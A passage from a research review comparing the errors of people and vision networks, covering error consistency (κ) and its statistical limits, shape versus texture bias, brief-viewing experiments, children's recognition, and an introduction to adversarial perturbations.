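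The κ between people and networks ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, according to the paper's chart, though its main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks now exceed human accuracy by methods that people don't use. The κ values alone can't establish this, because only one person judged each image, so there is no κ between two people to show whether 0.45 is low. If the κ between two people were also 0.45, the most humanlike network would be as close to a person as another person is.

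The results with stickers are better evidence. At full strength, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and some networks still named it correctly. Li and colleagues think these networks used the background that remained visible, such as water around a boat.

### Why accuracy limits κ

Two observers with different accuracies can't reach a κ of 1. Suppose a network is right on 95 of 100 images and a person on 80. Even if all 5 of the network's misses are among the person's 20, the two still disagree on 15 images, so the observed agreement is at most 0.85.

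p_e = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

κ ≤ (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.35

A κ of 0.35 means the greatest possible overlap for this pair, but it would mean moderate overlap for two observers who are both 80% correct. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is 0.

Two people usually have similar accuracies, so κ between them can reach higher values than κ between a person and a network. On the cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the correct answer, a network that classifies by texture is far less accurate than people, and that difference alone keeps κ low. Part of the gap in κ that Geirhos and colleagues found therefore comes from the difference in accuracy.

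In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive way to interpret κ. Suppose a network copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some images and makes its mistakes independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of images on which the network copied. If their accuracies differ, κ also depends on that difference, unless the person is right on exactly half the images, in which case κ equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy.

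Estimates of κ are also noisier than the early papers acknowledged. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. That is roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study, which had 160 to 640 images for each level of each distortion. The intervals were wider when the observers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and with few images the estimates were too low.

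Klein and colleagues then recalculated the 2021 results thousands of times, each time drawing a new random sample from the original answers. The main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than with networks, still held. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On the part of Brain-Score that uses κ, CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

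They recommend showing each observer at least 1,000 images and choosing distortions that leave accuracy at around 75%, and never above 90%. They also ask researchers to publish a confidence interval with every κ, which the LAION-C paper did not do.

κ also depends on the choice of images. In the invented example at the start, two observers who were each right on 900 of 1,000 images had a κ of 0.33. If a researcher added 100 images so dark that neither could recognise anything, κ would rise to 0.63, even though their answers on the original images would be the same. κ values from different sets of images therefore can't be compared directly.

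### Separate rankings for moderate and severe distortion

If κ depends on how hard the images are, an average over easy and hard images may hide how it varies. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the images and human answers from the 2021 study by difficulty for people. For each strength of each distortion, they calculated how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted images, relative to the normal spread between people. They then used a statistical model to divide the conditions into four groups, ranging from one where people did about as well as on undistorted images to one where they were only guessing. They left out the group where people were guessing, because guesses contain no information about how people see.

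They scored each network by combining κ with a measure of how often two observers who both miss an image give the same wrong answer. They then divided this score by the corresponding score for two people.

| Difficulty for people | Errors most like people's | Errors least like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

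Convolutional networks' agreement with people (κ) changed the most as distortion increased, dropping almost to zero with severe blur or noise. They agreed with people more than vision transformers did under mild distortion but less under severe distortion, so a study that tested only one of these levels would have missed the reversal. No network's errors were as close to a person's as another person's were.

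The two measures sometimes gave different results. When contrast was very low, people mostly failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. With moderate distortion, they often gave the same wrong answer, as if the distorted image suggested a particular object, and networks often gave that answer too.

These rankings don't show that a network's design determines its errors, because the vision-language models also learned from far more pictures than most of the others. Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design and training data.

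### Tests of leading vision-language models

The vision-language models in that ranking, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified for an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people. Only four of these also had a κ with people that matched the κ between two people, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. For the other 30, the median κ with people was 78% of the κ between two people.

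This is the best evidence so far that a network can be more accurate than people and still miss the images that people miss. But 80 images is far below the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and the confidence intervals are wide. Silhouettes also lack texture and background, both of which might mislead networks, and older networks had already come closest to people on this kind of image. Humanlike behaviour didn't carry over well to other tasks either. When Athreya and Malladi tested the same models on picking the odd one out of three colours or objects, the rankings only loosely matched those for silhouettes.

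*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of very simple questions, suggests that current models and people still find different things hard. Four people tried each question, and 18 models then answered those that at least three people had solved. On questions about images, the models were right 81% of the time when all four people had succeeded and 88% when one had failed. If models and people struggled with the same questions, the models should have done better on those that all four people solved. However, a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to slips rather than faulty questions, and one person's slip is weak evidence that a question is hard. The test also dropped every question that two or more people got wrong, so its results don't cover images that most people find difficult.

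### Texture and shape

The best-known explanation for why people and networks err differently is that networks rely more on texture. The tabby cat with elephant skin comes from a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make more than a thousand such images. Researchers summarise the answers as a shape bias:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

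When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people choose the shape about 96% of the time. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture 70–80% of the time.

To find out why networks preferred texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. When they trained ResNet-50 on these images, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design had not changed, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports a stronger shape bias in networks whose training imitates the way human eyesight develops, and *Language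 Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports one in networks trained with guidance from language.

The measure has several flaws, however. It ignores every image on which the answer matches neither shape nor texture. A network that gave 9 answers by shape, 1 by texture and 1,190 that matched neither would have a shape bias of 90%. In the usual test images, the texture also fills the background, so it covers a much larger area than the object. *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture from the background, and ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias as training on repainted images had given them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the repainting program can copy outlines along with the texture, so an answer counted as "texture" may be based on shape.

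Even a very strong shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network will make the same errors as people. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures, has a shape bias of 99%, slightly above people's, but its κ with people is only 0.31. Reliance on texture probably explains some of the difference between people and networks, though less than the cue-conflict images suggest.

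### Local parts and overall arrangement

A network may be able to identify an object from the shape of one part, such as a beak or a wheel, wherever that part appears in the picture. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets, which process small patches of an image separately and add up the evidence, ignoring where each patch was. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among a BagNet's five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. So a network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts, although this doesn't prove that ordinary networks ignore it.

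Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested ordinary networks more directly in 2022. They took silhouettes of animals, flipped the top half from left to right and rejoined it to the bottom half so that the outline stayed smooth. A bear treated this way keeps nearly all its local curves but no longer has the outline of a bear. People became much worse at naming the animals, but the change hardly affected the networks. This difference is good evidence that people and networks were using different information.

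Newer vision-language models may have a related weakness. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains pictures in which the details show one thing and the arrangement another, such as a scene of cats whose positions and shading spell out words. Other pictures show an animal made of typed symbols or a few scattered black patches. Eleven models averaged 18.7% over twelve such tasks, and the best reached 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample. But the models were right 78.4% of the time on ordinary photographs of animals.

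That comparison favours people. Pu and colleagues removed pictures in which people could not recognise the target, but kept those the models got wrong. A model scored zero if it described the cats correctly but missed the words. The models also had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The results show that these models often miss a hidden pattern that people can see, but not how often people and models would differ on pictures chosen without regard to how well either performed.

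### Noise, blur and fine detail

*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review by Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, still described convolutional networks as more sensitive than people to noise, blur and partly hidden objects. The best current networks are at least as accurate as people on such images, but their errors may still build up differently from people's as an image gets worse.

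In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the confusion patterns of people and 18 networks on the same 16-choice tests. From each pattern they derived a curve relating how much information about the picture survives in an observer's answers to how serious the observer's errors are. A smooth curve means that performance declines gradually, and a sharp bend means it stays steady and then collapses. People had smooth curves. Most kinds of network had steeper curves with sharper bends, including CLIP, which was as accurate as people. Vision transformers were the exception, with bends no sharper than people's.

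Training on many kinds of noise made networks more accurate than people but no more humanlike in this respect, because their curves became smoother than human curves. The curves of networks trained to prefer shape still had sharper bends than human curves. Caglar and colleagues compared confusion patterns, so their results add to the evidence from κ rather than repeating it.

Some of the difference may arise because networks receive more detail than people take in during a brief glance. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred images before a version of CLIP classified them, without retraining the model. Its κ with people, who had seen the sharp images, rose from 0.28 to 0.37. That is higher than the 0.31 of Imagen, which first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Some researchers had attributed Imagen's score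 to its having learned to generate pictures rather than just label them. But CLIP's κ rose to 0.35 when Wolff and colleagues shrank its images in the same way, so the loss of detail can account for Imagen's result.

The best amount of blur was close to what the human eye and brain impose on an image shown for 200 ms, as people pick up little fine detail in so short a time. If this explanation is right, matching people who have looked for longer should take less blur. Part of the rise in κ may have come from blur bringing CLIP's accuracy closer to people's, since the highest κ is possible only when a network is about as accurate as they are.

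### Scene context and object size

People also use the rest of a scene to decide what an object could be. In 2017 Miguel Eckstein and colleagues asked people to search pictures of scenes for particular objects, some of them far too large for the scene. One bathroom contained both a normal toothbrush and one the size of a broom. People often missed the giant objects, sometimes after looking straight at them, even though they were easier to see. The networks of the time were not especially likely to miss them.

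The networks made the opposite mistake and could be fooled by objects that had the target's shape but the wrong size, which people tended to dismiss. In real rooms, a toothbrush-shaped object as long as a broom is almost certainly not a toothbrush, so ignoring objects of the wrong size saves time and prevents false alarms. Eckstein and colleagues therefore regard people's misses as a side effect of a useful strategy. The study also shows that the choice of images can determine whether people or networks do better. A test full of giant objects would make people look worse than networks, while one full of wrongly sized lookalikes would make them look better.

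Networks also use context, but often as direct evidence for a label, as with the networks that named objects almost entirely covered by stickers. Context may also cause errors in current models. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), a study of a decade of scene-description models, reports that a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. Expectation might lead a person who had already noticed one gun to make the same mistake in a quick glance. No one seems to have tested people and current models for this kind of error with the same pictures.

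### Whether better networks are becoming less humanlike

For several years after AlexNet, networks that named objects more accurately also tended to resemble human and monkey vision more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that this trend has stopped and in some respects reversed.

The evidence about people comes from an online game called ClickMe, in which players marked the parts of a photograph they considered most useful for recognising the object. For each network, the researchers calculated which pixels most influenced its decision, then compared the resulting map with the players' map. The match improved as networks became more accurate, up to a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to images, which captured about half the variation in the human maps. Networks more accurate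 than that matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. The networks' match to recordings from monkeys' IT neurons rose and fell in a similar way.

Studies of errors have more favourable results. Larger training collections often raised κ in the 2021 study, vision-language models had the most consistently humanlike errors in Xu and colleagues' rankings, and four commercial models matched people on silhouettes. The findings disagree partly because the studies measure different things. Networks could come to share more of our errors while basing their answers on different parts of the image than people do, because the same errors can have different causes.

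Linsley and colleagues didn't use κ, so the effect of accuracy on κ can't explain the decline they report. But their maps have weaknesses. Players marked what they believed was useful, which may not be what their visual system used, and the influence of single pixels is only a rough guide to how a network reaches a decision. The comparison also covered networks trained or adjusted to classify ImageNet photographs, not the large commercial models that did best on silhouettes. Overall, the evidence shows that greater accuracy alone no longer makes a network likely to be more humanlike, but not that networks must become less humanlike as they improve.

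Linsley and colleagues agree that the decline is avoidable. They and others trained networks to classify pictures while penalising them for relying on different parts of the image from those ClickMe players had marked. The networks' maps then looked more like the human ones, as expected. More tellingly, the networks also made more humanlike decisions and better predicted the activity of monkeys' IT neurons, although the training had used no recordings from monkeys.

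## Experiments that limit how long people see an image

In most of the comparisons so far, people saw each image for 200 ms or more, long enough for some recurrent processing, while most of the networks made a single feedforward pass. This difference could explain why people and networks get different images wrong. The brain's first pass may be like a network's, with their answers diverging only after recurrent processing. If so, people who have no time for recurrent processing should make the same mistakes as networks.

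To test this idea, researchers shorten the presentation time and compare people with networks again. They would need to find a rise in error consistency (κ) between the two, as well as equal accuracy, to confirm it.

### Animals in a 20 ms flash

The idea owes a lot to research on how fast people can recognize what they see. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. People were right more than 90% of the time, even though they had never seen the photographs before. About 150 ms after the flash, a signal appeared at the front of the head only when there was no animal and people had to withhold their response. The brain had evidently told the two kinds of photograph apart by then. Signals need about 100 ms to reach IT, so only about 50 ms remained for anything beyond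 the first pass.

*Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness* describes how the speed of object recognition led researchers to assume that it takes only a single forward sweep through the visual system. Neural networks later seemed to fit this account. In 2014, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reported that the best networks of the time represented briefly shown objects about as well as IT cortex does.

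Neighbouring brain areas can exchange signals within fifty milliseconds. Spotting an animal may also be easier than naming an object, because photographs of animals could differ from other photographs in simple ways. Klein and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such differences are enough to solve the task.

### Hard images and late activity in IT

Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for images on which one pass might not be enough. They showed 1,320 images for 100 ms each to 88 people and two monkeys, who then chose which of two objects they had seen. AlexNet did the same task. They picked out 266 "challenge" images, on which the people and monkeys did far better than AlexNet (by at least 1.5 units of d′), and 149 "control" images, on which AlexNet did about as well as they did.

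They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For each 10 ms interval after an image appeared, they trained a classifier to identify the object from the recorded activity, and noted when its accuracy first matched the monkeys'. The median time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

IT and V4, the area before it, each began responding to both kinds of image at the same time, to within a fraction of a millisecond, so the delay was not simply due to signals arriving late. At around 150 ms, IT responded about 17% more strongly to the challenge images, which could reflect extra input from recurrent connections. The delay also appeared when the monkeys looked at the images without having to choose.

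The networks' top layers predicted about half of the variation in IT's first response, but less than 20% of the variation between 150 and 200 ms, when the objects in many of the challenge images became decodable from IT's activity. This is roughly what one would expect if networks resembled only the brain's first pass.

However, half of the variation in the early response remained unexplained, so the brain's first pass could still differ considerably from AlexNet's. Kar and colleagues also measured the timing of brain activity without interrupting it, so they did not test whether people deprived of the extra 30 ms would fail on the images that AlexNet failed on.

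In the same study, very deep convolutional networks predicted the late activity better than AlexNet did, and so did shallower recurrent networks. A recurrent network that runs its signals through the same few layers three times performs as many steps as a network with three times as many layers. A very deep network may therefore do in one pass what the brain does in several. If so, AlexNet might resemble a person who sees an image only briefly, but we would have no reason to expect the same of a network with a hundred layers.

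### Objects in unusual poses

Most people have no trouble recognising a chair lying on its back. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people still can after a very short look. They rotated three-dimensional models of 51 objects into odd positions and made pictures of them without backgrounds. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise. Participants then chose between two names for the object. Afterwards, everyone saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took about 2 seconds over each.

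| Observers | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks trained only on images | 99.6% | 67.1% |

When people saw images for 40 ms, they were about as accurate on rotated objects as the networks were. Klein and colleagues cite a similar result by Tyler Bonnen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which people beat networks at matching views of an object only when they saw the images for more than 100 ms.

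Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ for the rotated objects and found that the networks shared many more errors with one another than with people who had seen the pictures for 40 ms, even though the networks and these people were equally accurate.

The κ values alone are weak evidence, however, because hurried people guess. With two names to choose from, someone who recognises 40% of the objects and guesses the rest will be right about 70% of the time, which is close to what people scored. Under this simple model, nearly all of their errors are wrong guesses, which can match a network's errors only by chance. A low κ would then be little evidence of how people process the objects they do recognise.

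A second comparison suffers less from this problem because it averages over many answers, so lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out. The researchers had used another network, EfficientNet, to choose some poses that it recognised and some that it did not. The five tested networks also did worse on the poses that EfficientNet had missed, getting 54.2% right, compared with 80.0% of those it had recognised. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, even after a 40 ms view.

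Choosing poses that fool a network also makes networks look worse. But even on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, people with unlimited time were nearly 100% correct, while the best of the five networks scored 82%.

Some of the errors suggest what people and networks relied on. Networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people saw that the overall shape was wrong. After 40 ms, people often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline and colour, while the networks could use the pattern on the jellyfish's surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people who see an image only briefly use an object's structure, while networks use its details. They chose these examples after seeing the results and did not vary texture and structure separately, so this conclusion is plausible but untested.

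Even in 2024, not all models had this weakness. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly identified 97.7% of the rotated objects, close to the accuracy of people with unlimited time, while GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. These models received the two names along with the picture and could use the names to interpret it, as people could. Gemini's training data may also have included more pictures of objects at odd angles.

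A 40 ms view limits how much information people take in, so trouble recognising rotated objects after such a short view doesn't show that people need recurrent processing and that the short view prevents it. They may need a longer exposure rather than more processing.

### Six presentation times

Klein and colleagues tested whether people become more like networks when they see an image for less time. A single short duration can't show such a trend, so their touchscreen experiment used six durations between 8.3 and 267 ms, with a 200 ms mask after each image and 800 ms to respond. They call this idea the "reconciliation hypothesis" because it would reconcile the fact that networks predict brain activity well with the fact that they misclassify different images than people do.

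The hypothesis predicts that κ between people and networks will first rise and then fall as viewing time increases. At 8.3 ms people can hardly see the image, so they guess and κ should be near zero. At some slightly longer duration, they should see enough to recognise the object but have too little time for recurrent processing, and κ should peak. At still longer durations, recurrent processing should make people's answers less like the networks', and κ should fall.

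To keep responses fast, the researchers used eight categories instead of the usual 16: airplane, boat, car, bike, elephant, bear, dog and bird. They looked through about 8,000 photographs and removed any that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Each participant gave 5,760 answers over two sessions of about two hours. Some photographs were clear, and others were blurred or had added noise. The researchers needed these distortions because the networks made almost no mistakes on clear photographs.

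Four of the ten networks were older convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Five were more recent networks trained on larger datasets, two of them with CLIP's method. The tenth was a BagNet, which ignores how an object's parts are arranged. It served as a check because it should be unlike people.

People were about 40% correct after seeing an image for 17 ms, when guessing would give 12.5%. After 267 ms, they were correct on 95% of clear images, 91% of noisy ones and 87% of blurred ones. Blur reduced accuracy more than noise did at short durations, perhaps because the brain needs feedback to make up for missing detail.

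On the distorted images, κ between people and networks started near zero and rose with viewing time, without the expected hump. It never exceeded about 0.4, the level that earlier studies had found with 200 ms views. At viewing times of 17 ms and longer, people agreed with one another more than with the networks. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only the faster half of the answers, which came about 80 ms sooner on average.

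The rise in κ doesn't necessarily mean that people become more like networks when they look for longer, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. The most modern networks were about 85% correct on the distorted images. If a person is right on 40% of images and a network on 85%, the two can agree on at most 55%:

p_e = 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.43

κ ≤ (0.55 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.21

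So after a 17 ms view, κ with such a network would have been low even if the network had missed only images that the person also missed. The highest possible κ rises with longer views and reaches 1 when people match the network's accuracy. On the distorted images, people matched it somewhere between 17 and 267 ms, but κ stayed at or below 0.4. The lack of a peak in κ at these middle durations is evidence against the hypothesis, but the low κ at the shortest durations is not.

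Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have stopped all recurrent processing. Even excluding the time needed to tap a button, their participants had up to 200 ms for such processing after the first signals reached IT. The extra processing that Kar's challenge images needed took only about 30 ms. If the mask failed to prevent it, people may never have answered from a first pass alone. Klein and colleagues suggest reading people's decisions from brain recordings or very fast eye movements instead. The hypothesis could still be right if the likeness exists but taps come too late to reveal it, though networks would then resemble a stage of vision that people hardly ever act on.

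The experiment is consistent with the recordings from IT. Recurrent processing may be essential for hard images, as those recordings suggest, and the first pass may also differ between brains and networks. If both are true, preventing recurrent processing in people would make them less accurate without making their errors more like a network's.

The choice of photographs matters less when they are noisy or blurred than when they are clear. Klein and colleagues took theirs from the collection on which some of the networks had trained. For clear photographs, κ between ResNet-50 and a CLIP network was 0 on training photographs and 0.67 on ones held back from training. For noisy and blurred photographs, κ between networks was almost the same for both sets. Removing ambiguous photographs from the 2021 study also had little effect, lowering the average κ between people from 0.43 to 0.40.

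### Human scores under four viewing conditions

Viewing time also affects how models compare with people on tests that ask questions about pictures, now a common way to evaluate vision-language models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed how human baselines were reported in the papers that introduced 101 of these tests. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people had taken part. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Of the 47 numerical human scores, 40 were above 70%. The original studies may have been careful, but the papers don't give enough detail to repeat them.

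The researchers then took 96 questions from each of ten tests and reduced each question to two possible answers, so that guessing would always be right 50% of the time. One hundred people answered online and 20 in a laboratory. They saw each picture either for 80 ms or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only afterwards or both before and after. A mask always followed the picture. The table shows the online group's results, and its last column gives the κ between one person and the majority of the others.

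| Condition | Picture shown | Question first shown | Accuracy | Agreement between people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the picture | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the picture | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | No limit | After the picture | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | No limit | Before the picture | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but only 1.8 points when they had 80 ms. Knowing what to look for helps mainly when people have time to search, and 80 ms is too short to move the eyes. On one test of photographs of real-world scenes, people scored 24 points higher with a guided search than with a glimpse. On one question, all five people were right after a guided search, but only one of six was right after a glimpse.

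Some models therefore scored above or below people depending on how people had viewed the pictures. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people who had glimpsed the pictures, but only six scored higher than people who had searched them. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, well above people in every condition.

A further 33 people answered 192 of the questions with all the original options, up to five per question. Their accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than with two options, but it was still about 17 points higher with guided search than with a glimpse. The two-answer format therefore did not cause the effect of viewing time.

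Guided search also understates what people can do. On V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6%. They saw the pictures at widths of 2.5 to 6.7 inches, probably too small for the relevant details to be visible, and could not zoom in. V\* and two other tests with such details supplied 76% of the questions that people missed after a guided search but strong models got right. Many of those misses may therefore be due to the display rather than human vision. The researchers recommend guided search as the standard human baseline, but with zoom or full resolution for tests that depend on detail.

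### Models that glimpse and models that search

Kang and colleagues also asked which group of people each model's errors resembled most. Six of the 20 models work like CLIP and turn the picture into a list of numbers before receiving the question. If the question is about the colour of a small sign, these models can't go back to the picture to check. People who glimpse a picture and then read the question have a similar limitation. The other 14 models pass the picture and the question to a language model together, which is more like searching a picture with a question in mind.

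To compare errors, the researchers counted the questions that a model got right and the majority of a group of people got wrong, or the reverse. They divided this count by the number expected if the model had made its errors at random. This ratio is roughly 1 − κ, so a lower ratio means more shared errors. SigLIP, a model like CLIP, would have differed from the group that only glimpsed the images on about 430 of the 960 questions by chance. It differed on about 370, a ratio of 0.87, and its ratios for the other three groups were higher.

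Five of the six CLIP-like models resembled the glimpsing group most, and the sixth resembled the cued glimpsers. Of the 14 language-model systems, eight resembled people after guided search and three after free viewing. The remaining three, which were also the least accurate, resembled one of the two groups that saw each picture for 80 ms.

But every CLIP-like model was less accurate (57–64%) than every other model (66–94%), so accuracy alone might have produced this pattern. To check, the researchers shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among questions that people found about equally hard. This kept the model's accuracy and its tendency to fail on generally hard questions, but removed any closer match with particular people. After shuffling, every model resembled people who glimpsed the image more than people who searched it.

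Five of the six CLIP-like models were no more similar to people who saw the images briefly than the models' shuffled versions were. The models and these people seem to share low scores and a tendency to fail on hard questions, but little else that the test could detect. This makes sense because the models score only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their answers may be guesses.

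Nine of the 14 language-model systems, including all the strongest, resembled people who had time to look for the answer more than the systems' shuffled versions did. Accuracy therefore explains only part of the resemblance. These nine systems also seem to miss some of the same questions as those people.

The reason may be that these models keep more detail and can use the question to decide which details matter. When Kang and colleagues cut the image information given to one model to about an eightieth, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76% and its errors came to resemble those of free viewers rather than searchers. They also compared two models built on the same image network. The model that used the network as CLIP does made errors like those of people who glimpsed the image. The other was a larger model whose language component processed the image and question together, and its errors resembled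 those of searchers, although a smaller version's did not. All of these changes also affected accuracy, and the models differed in training, so the explanation remains tentative.

The researchers asked 12 models to predict the answers of someone who had seen the picture for 80 ms, and did the same for the other conditions. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but their errors did not become more like those of the people they were asked to imitate.

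Strong models resemble searchers only modestly, and the resemblance is somewhat uncertain. The highest κ between a model and a group was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one searcher and the others. For many models, a few dozen questions or fewer determined which group they resembled more. The researchers also paired CLIP-like models with stronger ones and removed questions until both were equally accurate. The stronger model then resembled searchers most in only 6 of the 16 pairs, though the CLIP-like model never did.

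People who looked for longer also agreed with one another more. Their majority answer therefore contained less guesswork, so any model with partly humanlike errors would match it better. When the researchers roughly corrected for this, only four of the 14 language-model systems still resembled searching people most. The same effect may have contributed to the rise in κ with viewing time in the touchscreen experiment, where people's agreement with one another also rose before levelling off.

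Klein and colleagues found that a network's design and training made no reliable difference to κ beyond their effect on accuracy, while Kang and colleagues found a difference between two families of models. These results may not conflict, because the first study asked only what the main object was, and none of its networks could use a question to examine a picture. The families differ most where the answer depends on more than naming an object. In a side test by Kang and colleagues, CLIP-like models were slightly better than the others at naming flowers and objects (96% and 99%, against 93% and 94%) but close to guessing on questions about how things in a picture were related.

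Neither study supports the idea that people make errors like those of networks when they are hurried. In one, reducing the viewing time never made people's errors more like the networks' errors. In the other, the strongest models had most in common with people who had taken their time.

### Images that need a longer look

Viewing time can also measure how hard an image is to recognise. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, flashed photographs and asked people to name the object. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest flash that lets people recognise it. The flashes lasted from 17 ms to 10 seconds, The Decoder reports, and the photographs came from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

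The standard collections turned out to contain mostly easy images, which people can name after a very brief flash. A network can therefore score highly while failing on many of the images that people need more time to recognise. In MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy*, Cummings said that the accuracy of the best networks of 2023 still depended on how hard people found the images. This suggests that images that are hard for people tend to be hard for networks too. People and networks may still fail on different images within the hard group, and κ would show that difference.

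Some images take people far longer to recognise than any of the durations in the touchscreen experiment. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used minimal images, which are small pieces of photographs that people can only just recognise, and can't if the pieces are reduced any further. People recognised whole objects after 50 ms, but had to view some of the pieces for much longer, sometimes seconds, to reach the same accuracy. The study suggests that during this time people repeatedly compare the details inside the piece with what they remember of the object, for instance to work out which line is the edge of an ear. The delay wasn't due to filling in hidden parts, because nothing covered the pieces.

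Such long views also give people time to move their eyes, which they usually do every 200 to 250 ms. An advantage that appears only after a second or two may therefore come from looking again rather than from recurrent processing of the first glance. The same applies to the unhurried viewers of rotated objects, who took about 2 seconds, but not to the gain between 40 and 150 ms.

### Young children

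Adults have decades of experience seeing objects blurred, half hidden or at odd angles. Children have much less, so testing them helps show whether fast recognition depends on long experience.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed children aged 3 to 5 drawings of objects for 100 to 300 ms, with a mask before and after. Some outlines were complete, while others were distorted or had pieces missing. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, the longer version of the study, reports that even 3-year-olds could identify objects after 100 ms. Scenes seem to need even less time. Watson and colleagues (2025) found that children aged 5 and 6 categorised scenes better than chance after seeing them for only 32 ms, though older children did better still.

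The children in the outline experiment also outperformed most of the networks they were compared with. Ayzenberg's employer, Temple University (2025), reports that the only networks to do better had trained on more images than a person could ever see. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, which tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted photographs. Even the youngest coped with the distortions better than networks trained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the children resembled adults more than they resembled networks.

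After a short masked view, 3-year-olds recognized objects with broken outlines better than most networks with far more training. If such a view limited people to something like a network's single pass, the children should have done no better than those networks. The result suggests that people and networks already differ in the first tenth of a second or so of looking, though better accuracy alone doesn't prove that children and networks miss different pictures.

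## Images altered to mislead networks, shown to people

Researchers can alter an image in a way known to mislead a network and test whether it also misleads people. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. In the standard example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon, though people still see a panda. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the pattern was too faint to store in an ordinary image file.

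Perturbations test whether people and networks make errors for the same reasons more directly than ordinary photographs do. Blur can mislead any observer, but a perturbation is calculated using the network, so it alters whatever that network relies on. If a perturbation that makes the network label a panda "gibbon" also pushes people towards "gibbon", they probably rely on some of the same information. This reasoning works only if the change is small, because a large change could make the panda look like a gibbon to any observer.

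### The size of a perturbation

To make a perturbation, a program calculates how the network's answer would change if each pixel value went up or down slightly. It shifts each value in the direction that favours a wrong answer, and repeats this until the change reaches a set limit. The program can aim for any wrong answer or for a particular one.

Researchers often measure the size of the change with the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. If δ₁ is the change to the first number in the image, δ₂ the change to the second, and so on:

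size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

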